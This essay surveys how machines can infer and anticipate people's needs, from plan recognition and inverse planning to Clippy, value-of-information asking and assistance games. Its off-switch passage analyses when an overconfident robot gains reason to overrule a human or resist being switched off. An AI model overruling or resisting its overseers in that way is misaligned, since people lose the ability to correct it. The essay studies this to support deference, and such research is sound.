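*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a machine can learn what experts leave unsaid. The study used excerpts from real online maths lessons with children in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt ended with a child's mistake and was paired with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. In one excerpt, a child says that Mike has ten cookies left after eating three of his four. The novice praises the attempt and awards a point. The expert also praises the attempt, then suggests drawing the four cookies and erasing three.

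Another team had already interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the excerpts and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps. The second was to acknowledge the child's effort, and the last was to end with encouragement. In the experts' framework, encouragement was only one of about ten options.

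The researchers then recruited people with no experience tutoring maths and gave them one of several guides, or none. The analysis included 456 participants, each of whom replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far the novices' scores fell below those of experts who had replied to the same mistakes.

| Guidance given to the novices | Gap below experts |
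|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing the lessons | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the lessons, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Experts' own framework | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the lessons, with no limit | −0.09 |

Novices using GPT-4o's guide (last row) scored about as well as the experts, though the estimate is too uncertain to establish that they were equal. The guide improved scores by about half a point over the experts' own framework, a statistically significant difference. Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o write replies to 122 mistakes it had not seen. The replies based on its own guide scored 0.25 points higher than those based on the experts' framework and 0.68 points higher than the experts' real replies.

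GPT-4o scored the replies, and its scores may not match human judgment. To check this, eight experienced tutors rated a sample without knowing where each reply came from. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall and 0.54 for usefulness. The main findings about LLM-written replies held up with newer Claude models, but the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku did not benefit from the guides it extracted. Nobody measured whether the children would have learned more.

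Cho and colleagues take the results as support for Polanyi, since the experts knew more than they told the interviewers, but the details suggest a more modest explanation. Almost all of the clear advantage over the experts' framework was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. When the researchers gave GPT-4o general tutoring tips from two university websites, its replies scored about as well overall as those based on its own guide. They scored at least as well on caring but lower on usefulness. So the LLM may have combined sound maths teaching with advice about encouragement that other teachers had already put into words. Direct instructions may also be easier for a novice to follow than a menu of options.

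This looks more like Collins's relational tacit knowledge, which people could state if asked the right question, than like Polanyi's knowledge of a face. It is still useful evidence about anticipation. A child who gets a sum wrong rarely asks for encouragement, but the experts gave it anyway, and from their behaviour the model identified encouragement as something a tutor should give every time.

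### The broken leg

The best objection to this approach is that patterns learned from past cases may fail in unusual ones, where anticipation matters most. The traveller has probably already arranged what she needs on ordinary trips, so she would be most grateful for help when something unexpected happens.

Meehl considered a version of this problem in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* explains that the clinician would be right to ignore the formula, but Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have such clear evidence and tend to think they have it when they don't. Overruling a formula's yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician picks. If the formula is right 80% of the time and the clinician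 picks cases at random, about four out of five changes will replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

That is a good defence of formulas in general, but it counts every case equally. If one trip in a hundred is unusual, an assistant that handles every ordinary trip perfectly and every unusual one badly would be 99% accurate, but it would still fail a traveller who ran out of her medicine at night.

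Machines can also learn the wrong pattern. Budding describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses but was relying on a watermark that appeared in all the horse pictures. The test pictures had the same watermark, so the classifier did well on them, and the mistake went unnoticed until someone checked how it worked. The LLMs that recommended the car to survivors of an apocalypse probably made a similar mistake.

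A defender of learned intuition can reply that an LLM is much less rigid than Meehl's formula. If someone mentions the broken leg, the model can take it into account even if no programmer planned for it. Many unusual situations are also new combinations of familiar things. The traveller's assistant may never have met a passenger who lands at midnight without her medicine, but its training text includes plenty about late flights, missed doses and pharmacies that close early. People's intuition about new situations also comes only from what they already know about familiar things.

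People can also notice when a case doesn't fit. Kahneman and Klein describe doctors who realise that a patient matches no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. They consider this ability a mark of real expertise. The recognition account allows for a machine to learn it too, since "this looks unlike anything I have seen" is itself a judgment based on past cases. But training mostly on ordinary trips gives an assistant little practice at it, and a high average score won't reveal the weakness, so developers would have to collect the unusual nights and test the assistant on them separately.

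## Inferring intentions from what people do and say

Many engineers think that reading intentions is a form of inference that a programmer can write down as steps for a machine to carry out. On this view, a person who guesses what the traveller needs works backwards, perhaps without noticing, from what she did or wrote to the goal that best explains it. If they are right, the method might cope better with unusual nights, because it works out what the traveller is trying to do and doesn't depend on having seen many passengers like her.

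### The clerk at the station

Researchers began building programs of this kind in the 1970s. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) described understanding someone's actions as inferring their goal and fitting the actions into a plan. It offered a system, BELIEVER, as a psychological theory of how human observers do this.

At about the same time, Perrault, Allen and Cohen applied the idea to conversation in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*. Most of their examples involve an information clerk at a railway station. A passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, and the clerk answers, "At 6:15 at Gate 7." The passenger did not ask for the gate, but the clerk infers that he wants to board the train and can't do so without knowing where it leaves from. The clerk anticipates this small need by looking for obstacles in the passenger's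 plan.

Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, describe a program that played the clerk. Asked "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?", it could reason roughly as follows:

1. Taken literally, the passenger wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
2. People who want to know whether something is true often want it to be true, so he probably wants the clerk to know the time.
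3. The clerk's knowledge would be useful to him because the clerk could then tell him the time.
4. If the clerk told him, he would know the time himself, so that is probably what he wants.

The clerk therefore replies, "Yes, at 3:15." Rules like these can lead to silly conclusions, so the program rated how plausible each one was. It gave a lower rating to any interpretation in which people try to bring about something they believe is already true. What a speaker wants also depends on context. A parent leaving a child at the station might ask the child the same question and want only a yes.

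Perrault and his co-authors simplified the clerk's job by letting the clerk assume that every passenger wants either to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one. With only two goals to consider, the clerk can make sense of even a question as short as "The 3:15 train to Windsor?"

Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, made this kind of assumption explicit. He concentrated on "keyhole" recognition, in which the observer can't assume that people are trying to make their intentions clear. In his example, the program can recognise four activities: hiking, hunting, robbing banks and cashing cheques. If someone gets a gun, the program infers that he will either hunt or rob a bank. If he then goes to a bank, it infers that he is robbing it, because it chooses the explanation with the fewest separate plans. Cashing a cheque on the way to a hunting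 trip would also explain both actions, but it would involve two plans instead of one.

These conclusions follow only if the list of plans is complete. Kautz called this assumption fundamental to his approach and recommended the approach only where a designer can list in advance all the ways of achieving a goal. He also pointed out that reasoning with probabilities usually involves the same assumption, because the probabilities of the listed explanations must add up to one.

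### Planning in reverse

Kautz saw a major advantage in probabilities, which is that they can make some plans likelier than others from the start. Far more people cash cheques than rob banks. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used this idea to model how people read each other. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what someone did and works out the goal, using Bayes' rule:

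$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees the action. The term before it is the likelihood, which is how probable the action would be if the person had that goal. To calculate the likelihood, Baker and colleagues assumed that people usually choose actions that serve their goals but sometimes slip:

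$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \propto e^{\,\beta \times \text{value of the action for that goal}}$$

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. When β is zero, she acts at random, and her actions carry no information about her goals. Suppose she needs a car, and opening a map is worth one unit more to her than opening her messages. If β is 1, she is about 2.7 times as likely to open the map as her messages, and if β is 3, she is about 20 times as likely.

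Now suppose the traveller's assistant considers three possible needs and sees her open a map. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Possible need | Prior | Probability of opening a map | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Someone to tell the host | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| A later meeting | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.45, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Opening the map makes it more likely that the person needs a car, because people who need a car open maps more often. It doesn't distinguish between the other two needs, whose probabilities stay in the ratio of three to two.

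Baker and colleagues tested their model on people who watched a dot move through a maze containing three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused along the way, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In one maze, the shortest route to both A and B went around a solid wall, and viewers who saw the dot take that route rated the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that provided a short cut to B, viewers who saw the dot go around the wall instead of taking the short cut thought B much less likely, as the model predicted.

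In this experiment, which had 16 participants, the best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings. In a second experiment, 16 people judged what the dot's goal had been at earlier points on its path, and the correlation was 0.95. The best model allowed the goal to change along the way. A model that assumed one fixed goal had correlations of only 0.82 and 0.57 in the two experiments.

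A much simpler rule did nearly as well as the full model, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.91. It assumed that the dot was heading for whatever it had last moved towards. The full model was clearly better mainly in a small set of cases where the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was informative. The experiments show that people's judgments in mazes fit inverse planning very well, but they give less reason to think that people normally do anything like the full calculation. They also don't test how people come up with possible goals, because the goals were marked on the screen.

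Engineers developed a closely related method for machines, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine has a reward function, which scores what happens, and learns to behave in ways that earn a high total. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) reverses the problem by starting with behaviour, assuming it is the best possible, and looking for the reward function that would explain it. A machine could use this method to learn a skill from an expert who never explains it.

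Ng and Russell found that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A function that scores every outcome as zero fits any behaviour, because no action is then worse than any other. They suggested preferring a function that scores the observed behaviour as far above the alternatives as possible. This is sensible, but it does not guarantee that the chosen function is the person's real one.

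### The need that is not on the list

Suppose the traveller's father is collecting her, and she opened the map to tell him where to wait. The assistant's list does not include this possibility, so it puts the chance that she needs a car at 67%. She then looks up the airport's pick-up area. If people who need a car do this with probability 0.4, and people with either of the other two needs do it with probability 0.05, the estimate for the car rises to 94%, even though she took both actions to meet her father.

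The probabilities change if the list includes the possibility that her father is picking her up. Suppose this has a prior of 0.4 and the other needs share the remaining 0.6 in their old proportions. If a traveller whose father is coming opens a map with probability 0.6 and looks up the pick-up area with probability 0.5, the same two actions make it 61% likely that her father is coming and 37% likely that she needs a car. Since the threshold for a non-refundable booking is one half, the assistant should book a car at the earlier 94% but not at 37%.

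The mistake happens because the calculation divides all the probability among the listed needs, however badly they fit. Before this step, a programmer could check whether every need on the list makes the actions improbable, in which case the list is probably missing something. That check would not help here, because needing a car explains both actions fairly well. Adding "something else" to the list is a better precaution, although the programmer must then decide how likely someone with an unspecified need is to open a map.

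### What speakers mean beyond their words

The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed in 2012, applies the same reasoning to language. It treats a sentence as an action, and the listener asks why the speaker chose it over other things she could have said.

Suppose the traveller writes from the airport, "Some of my bags have arrived." This is literally true even if all of them have, yet most people would conclude that at least one is missing. The model explains this in three stages:

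$$L_0(w \mid u) \propto T(u,w)\,P(w)$$

$$S_1(u \mid w) \propto e^{\,\alpha\,[\ln L_0(w \mid u) \,-\, C(u)]}$$

$$L_1(w \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Here w is a possible situation, u is a sentence, and P(w) is the situation's prior probability. L₀ is an imaginary literal-minded listener who rules out only the situations in which the sentence is false. T is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. S₁ is a speaker who picks sentences that would inform this listener without taking too much effort, C. The number α plays the same role as β. L₁ is the listener we are interested in, who infers the situation from the speaker's choice of sentence.

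Suppose that either all her bags have arrived or only some have, with equal probability. Set α to 1 and ignore effort. A literal listener who hears "some" gives each possibility a probability of one half, while one who hears "all" is certain that every bag has arrived. A speaker with all her bags would therefore say "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. A speaker with a missing bag can truthfully say only "some". A listener who takes this into account and hears "some" puts the probability of a missing bag at 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. The assistant could then look up how to report lost luggage before she asks.

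The answer depends on what else she could have said. If she finds it easy to ask her assistant for a car, her not asking is some evidence that she doesn't want one, but it is much weaker evidence if she tends to hint because she dislikes giving orders. So the assistant has to know how she talks as well as what the words mean.

The rational speech act model is also about what speakers are trying to convey, but people have needs they aren't trying to convey. Allen and Perrault drew a similar distinction. If the passenger meant his question about the Windsor train as a request, a clerk who can't give the time owes him an explanation. If he was asking only whether the clerk knew the time, "yes" is a complete answer, and a clerk who adds the time is being kind.

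A traveller who wrongly believes that the trains run all night can't be hinting that she needs a car. To help her, the assistant must consider her plan, which is to reach her friend's house on a train that doesn't exist. Looking for obstacles, as the clerk does, suits this case better than analysing her message.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Inverse planning treats mistakes as random, but people also repeat the same mistakes. If the traveller forgets to eat before every evening flight, a model that assumes mistakes are random may infer that she likes to arrive hungry.

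Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An observer sees only the behaviour, so even one who could predict everything she would ever do could not work out what she wants without making assumptions about how she plans.

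Suppose the traveller always stays up late before early meetings. All of these explanations fit:

- She wants to be rested but is bad at going to bed.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly.
- She wants nothing in particular and simply behaves this way.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and gets everything wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation does not work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The last three explanations are among the shortest, because each needs little more than a record of her behaviour. The sensible one also has to specify when and how strongly her biases affect her. Every explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length that reverses both her goals and her way of pursuing them, and predicts the same behaviour.

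These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue only informally that the sensible explanation must be long, and they label this a conjecture. But the basic difficulty does not depend on their measure of simplicity. An assistant that assumed the traveller wants to do whatever she does would help her stay up, even though she might need sleep.

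Her words alone do not solve the problem, because speaking is also behaviour. "I should have gone to bed" is evidence that she wanted sleep only if people who say such things usually mean them. We assume they do, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can judge each other only because they share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and which ways of pursuing them are reasonable. Observing behaviour alone cannot establish these assumptions.

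The result applies equally to people, so it does not show that machines must do worse. Someone still has to supply the assumptions, however, and LLMs offer a fairly good way to do so. People often write about each other's mistakes, as when a novelist describes a man who meant to call his sister and forgot. An LLM can learn from this text how people usually tell whether someone's behavior reflects what they wanted or was a mistake. Its developers still have to decide that it should trust these judgments, which differ between cultures and sometimes change with the wording of the question.

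### Using language models to propose the goals

Older systems needed a programmer to list a person's possible goals. Several recent systems get the list from an LLM and use Bayesian inference to weigh the goals. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system in which the LLM proposes hypotheses about what a person prefers and estimates how likely various actions would be if each were true. After the person acts, the system uses these estimates to update the probability of each hypothesis. The aim is to combine the LLM's broad knowledge of possible motives with the rigor of an explicit calculation.

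*AutoToM* (2025) extends this to beliefs as well as goals. An LLM generates possible values for each hidden part of a person's state of mind, and the system discards the unlikely ones before calculating. It can also reason about what one person thinks another believes. In the traveller's case, it might consider whether she thinks her host already knows about the delay.

An LLM can estimate how likely a person's words or actions are under each possible goal by simulating someone with that goal. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes GOOD, a method that has an LLM play a user with each candidate goal, then checks how well the real user's words fit. GOOD adds and removes goals during the conversation, so it can consider goals that were missing from its first list. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination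 Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person look at the same construction from different sides. The LLM predicts what the person would do under each possible goal and compares these predictions with what the person did, which avoids calculating the best course of action for every goal.

A better list can't make up for uninformative evidence. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a model sees someone put down block D and must say which arrangement of blocks the person is building. None of the candidate goals depends on D in a way that distinguishes it from the others, so the model correctly rates them all equally. In another case, the first move suggests goals involving block P, and the model favours those, but P plays no prominent part in the real goal. A person might easily have made the same mistake. An assistant that has seen the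 traveller do only one thing should usually remain quite unsure what she needs.

### Learning a person's aims from their screen

An assistant has more evidence about what someone needs if it can observe what they do all day. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that turns emails or screenshots into statements about the user, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system might record with a confidence of 1.0 that the user has an invitation, and with a confidence of 0.4 that he needs to buy or rent a suit. When new evidence arrives, the system looks up related statements and revises them. Each statement also has a rate of decay, because "is debugging a memory leak" goes out of date much sooner than "is a PhD student".

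Eighteen people gave the system their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as accurate, including all the statements in which the system had the highest confidence. Simpler versions that could not look up earlier statements were almost as accurate, at 73% and 74%. This suggests that the LLM could already draw reasonable conclusions from the emails without the additional components.

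The additional machinery did improve the confidence scores. The researchers measured these with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that revised statements without searching for relevant earlier ones. It seems too generous to call the full system well calibrated, as the researchers do, because someone who gave every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much but could make an assistant keep quiet when it should speak.

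Five people then used an assistant called Gumbo, which learned about them from their screens for a day and made suggestions for the next four. They judged 79% of its statements accurate. Its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by giving every statement a confidence of 50%. The participants rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and two wanted to keep using it. All five knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance.

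Some of the suggestions were perceptive. One participant usually explores a new idea by making a bare outline of how it relates to their work. Gumbo inferred this habit from their screen and made such an outline for a framework the participant had just discovered. Another enjoys planning trips, so Gumbo offered ideas for a honeymoon without trying to plan the whole trip. But it also suggested things that people were already doing or had finished, and about 21% of its suggestions were on the right track but failed when it tried to carry them out. In the email study, the system mistook the subject of a phishing message for one of the recipient's interests.

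In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) try to predict what a person will do next on their phone, a task that is easier to score. They collected a month of phone use from 20 people, about 360,000 actions in all. Their model, LongNAP, analyses what the user is doing, searches its notes on earlier behaviour and then predicts the next action. To train it, they wait to see what the user does and have another LLM score how well the prediction matches, from 0 to 1.

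LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5 in 17.1% of cases, and in 26% of the cases where it was highly confident. Its average score was 39% higher than that of the best method that prompted an existing model. These results are good given how many things a person might do next, but a score of 0.5 allows for considerable error. In one example, the user switches between a cricket match and charts from an experiment. A prediction that scored 0.52 gets the match and the charts right but many of the individual steps wrong.

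Even perfect predictions of behavior would not be enough to anticipate people's needs. The paper's example is a user who snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. The model might correctly predict that they will snooze it again, dismiss it and open their phone, but those predictions would not show whether they need more sleep or someone to get them out of bed. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

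Other recent projects aim more directly at motives. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) instructs an LLM to use what users do to work out what they think or feel, which it "can only" infer. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) looks beyond single tasks to what psychologists call personal strivings, the things a person is typically trying to achieve in life. As its subtitle says, it aims to create these goals together with the user. This seems wise, since a record of someone's screen doesn't show whether a behavior reflects a lasting ambition or a bad habit.

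### Does this remove tacit knowledge?

The engineers have written down how to weigh explanations, but not how to think of them or how likely each is to begin with. Before anyone can apply Bayes' rule, someone has to think of the possibility that the traveller's father is coming and pick it out from countless others, which is the relevance problem again. The priors also depend on a good deal of unstated knowledge. A prior of 0.3 for telling the host depends on whether hosts in her circle wait up for late guests, and Collins thought people could learn that kind of custom only by living in a community.

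The station clerk program got this knowledge from its designers, who knew why people go to stations. The newer systems get much of it from an LLM. Nobody can extract it from the model's weights as a set of rules, and the model might not be able to explain why it considered a father before a taxi-driving cousin. So tacit knowledge has moved from the programmer to the network. This is evidence that people can't write down the whole skill, but a machine may still have it.

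Separating the list from the weighing also lets someone inspect the list, notice that the father is missing and add him. If the traveller says he often collects her, the assistant can raise his prior without retraining the LLM. And the arithmetic gives the same answer every time, as Meehl's formulas did.

The approach can still fail if the LLM's estimates are poor, even if the arithmetic is correct. An LLM can easily list a relative picking the traveller up as a possibility, but it is much harder for it to estimate how likely this is for her if she arranged it by phone and it appears nowhere on her screen. Reasoning about the map won't reveal the arrangement, but asking her a short question would.

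## Asking instead of guessing

A machine that can only roughly predict what people need might still serve them well if it could estimate its own uncertainty and asked when the answer would change what it did. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, developed much of this approach in the 1990s, in a project that led to the animated paperclip assistant in Office.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

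The Lumière project began in 1993 and aimed to infer software users' needs from what they did and typed. The researchers first tested how well human experts could do this, as Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) describe in *The Lumière Project*. Volunteers worked on spreadsheet tasks in Excel and were told that an experimental help system would sometimes guess how to help them. The guesses really came from Excel experts in another room, who could see the volunteers' screens but didn't know what tasks they had been given.

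The experts knew the software well but had a limited view of the user. They could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes they understood only after a period of confusion. Bad advice was also surprisingly harmful. Volunteers took it seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts saw this as a sign that they had guessed right and gave more of the same advice. With practice, they gave advice less often, broke it into small steps and phrased it conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do x, then...".

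The team then built a prototype for Excel that covered about 40 problems a user might have. It looked for signs of trouble, such as searching through several menus, undoing a recent action or pausing after a burst of activity. From these it estimated what help the user needed and, separately, how likely the user was to want help at that moment. It offered help unprompted only when the second estimate passed a threshold that the user could change. *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's history of the work, describes a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more", and a small window that showed an apology and disappeared if the user ignored it.

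Microsoft released the Office Assistant, whose default character was the paperclip, with Office 97. It covered thousands of possible goals, but it kept no lasting record of a user's skill, considered only the most recent events, and ignored those events when interpreting a typed question. It also left out the estimate of whether the user wanted help. The Bayesian part of the system worked only when someone asked for help, and fairly simple rules decided when the character would pop up with a tip. Horvitz writes that the researchers had worried this would distract people. Salon (1997) reported that publicity for the product nevertheless promised it would anticipate users' needs, while Horvitz played down its abilities.

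Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a memoir from the Office team's side, calls one rule the real mistake. When someone typed "Dear" and a name, then pressed return, Clippy said they seemed to be writing a letter. Anyone who accepted its help got a complicated series of options, most of which people never used. The memoir partly blames the technology, which it says could not handle so many commands, and notes that human experts also find it hard to know when to step in. According to the memoir, Horvitz later told *The Economist* that the problem was that Microsoft had used too little of his team's work.

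Neither side compares the full system with the one Microsoft sold, so it is hard to say who was right. But better inference about goals would not have fixed the letter rule, because people who type "Dear" and a name usually are writing a letter, and most of them don't need help with it.

### Acting, asking or waiting

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out twelve principles for such systems. It advises designers to consider uncertainty about what the user wants, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and have the system ask the user when an important doubt remains, while taking into account the burden of needless interruptions. It also recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the system is unsure.

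Horvitz's example is LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on this estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with an appointment filled in. If it couldn't identify a day, it showed the whole week. It also learned how long people liked to spend reading a message before they wanted the calendar, and waited longer after longer messages. Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like an "intuitive, courteous butler" who notices when someone is too busy to answer and leaves them alone.

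LookOut chose whichever option had the highest expected value. Suppose that booking the traveller a car is worth 3 if she wants one and costs 5 if she doesn't. Asking costs 1 because it interrupts her, and if she says yes, the assistant books the car. Waiting is worth 0. If p is the probability that she wants a car, the expected values are:

$$\text{Book: } 3p - 5(1-p) = 8p - 5 \qquad \text{Ask: } 3p - 1 \qquad \text{Wait: } 0$$

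Asking beats waiting when 3p − 1 is above 0, which means p is above 1/3. Booking beats asking when 8p − 5 is above 3p − 1, which means p is above 0.8. The assistant should therefore wait when p is below 1/3, ask when p is between 1/3 and 0.8, and book when p is above 0.8.

| Probability that she wants a car | Book | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −3.40 | −0.40 | 0 | Wait |
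| 0.37 | −2.04 | 0.11 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.94 | 2.52 | 1.82 | 0 | Book |

The assistant's estimate was 0.67 after it saw her open a map. If it couldn't ask, it should book a car, because booking beats waiting whenever the estimate is above 0.625. Asking is worth three times as much as booking because it avoids the one-in-three chance of an expensive mistake.

The best argument for asking instead of guessing is that an assistant that can ask has much less need for precise estimates. An assistant that puts the probability at 0.4 and one that puts it at 0.75 disagree a good deal about the traveller, but both should ask her the same question.

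If a question has cost c, the assistant should ask when p lies between c/3 and 1 − c/5. This middle range narrows as c rises and closes when c reaches 1.875. If the traveller is asleep or giving a talk, c might be higher than that, and the assistant should then choose between booking and waiting. It might also do best to hold the question until she is free, if the car can still be booked then.

The last row of the table shows a more serious weakness. The assistant's list of possibilities left out her father, so its estimate was 0.94 and it would book an unwanted car without asking. With her father on the list, the estimate was 0.37 and the assistant would ask. The rule works only if the machine's measure of its own uncertainty is roughly right, and overlooking a possibility can make the machine too confident.

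### Why uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask

In Horvitz's scheme, the designer adds asking as an option and assigns it a value. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more general setting, now usually called an assistance game, in which asking can emerge as part of the best strategy. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Together they try to maximise:

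$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here s is the situation at each moment t, and the two a's are the actions of the human and the robot. R is the reward, γ makes later rewards count for less, and θ stands for what the person wants. The machine never sees θ, so it can do well only by learning what the person wants. This gives it a reason to watch, ask and accept correction even though nobody has rewarded it for doing these things.

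The person also has a reason to teach the robot. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as they would if no one were watching, but someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is. In another example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips, and a robot that saw this would probably make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each to show that she values them almost equally, and the robot understands this, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. That gain of 3.2 outweighs the 0.04 she loses by making a staple instead of a second paperclip.

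The same reasoning gives a machine an incentive to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that can act immediately or announce its plan and let a human switch it off. Suppose the traveller's assistant can announce a booking without penalty and let her cancel it. When p is two-thirds, booking at once is worth 0.33. Announcing the plan first is worth 2 if she cancels every booking she doesn't want and keeps every one she does.

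If she sometimes makes the wrong choice, the assistant's confidence starts to matter. If it is two-thirds sure that she wants the car, it still does better by letting her decide unless she is wrong more than about 45% of the time. If it is 98% sure, it does better to overrule her once she is wrong more than about 3% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too certain has less reason to defer to an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain defers so often that it is little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves for a related model that when people are not fully rational, a robot will keep deferring only if it remains uncertain.

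Overconfidence can also stop a machine from learning that it is wrong. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, a block on the side fits both shapes, while a block on top fits only one. If the person wants the shape that the top block doesn't fit, and the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants the other, nothing she can do with the blocks will stop it from building the wrong one. The problem disappears if the robot assumes that she chooses her moves partly to inform it, because a block on the side then signals which shape she wants. She could also tell the robot which shape she wants, if it could understand her.

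### Building a house without seeing the plan

For years researchers could solve assistance games only when there were very few possible goals, because the machine has to plan while unsure both what the person wants and what she will do next. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled these games up using the building game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and starts to build it, while an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or removing a block correctly earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

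A standard learning method did badly because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing moves. A neural network learns to predict the plan and the person's next action, and the system uses these predictions to search for helpful moves. AssistanceZero trained with a simulated builder based partly on recordings of five people.

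When tested with the simulated builder, AssistanceZero built about 26% of each house, and the builder had to place or remove 179 blocks instead of 245. With an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, which built about 3%, the builder still had to place or remove 241. Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants and rated their helpfulness out of 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

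This is good evidence that a machine can help with a goal it hasn't been told, and that training it to deal with uncertainty can work better than training it to copy a helper. But the assistant learned only from what people built and couldn't ask questions. The people also had a finished plan in front of them, whereas the traveller may not have thought about how she will leave the airport.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to LLMs that can ask users questions. Its system, REVOIR, has an LLM propose several things the user might want and assess how well each fits the conversation. For each possibility, REVOIR simulates how the user would answer a question and what the system would do next. It asks the question only if the expected improvement in its actions outweighs the downside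 of asking.

In simulated cooking tasks where the user had unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied between 56% and 59% of those preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about six percentage points. However, REVOIR had seen examples of other users' preferences in these tests. Without them, it only roughly matched the assistant that always asked, though with an eleventh of the questions. Knowing what people tend to like therefore probably explains a good deal of REVOIR's higher scores, and the method's clearest contribution is avoiding needless questions.

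In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR also asked less when users could easily correct its answer afterwards, which is sensible. But LLMs simulated all the users, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that tests with real people, who have their own odd habits, are an important next step.

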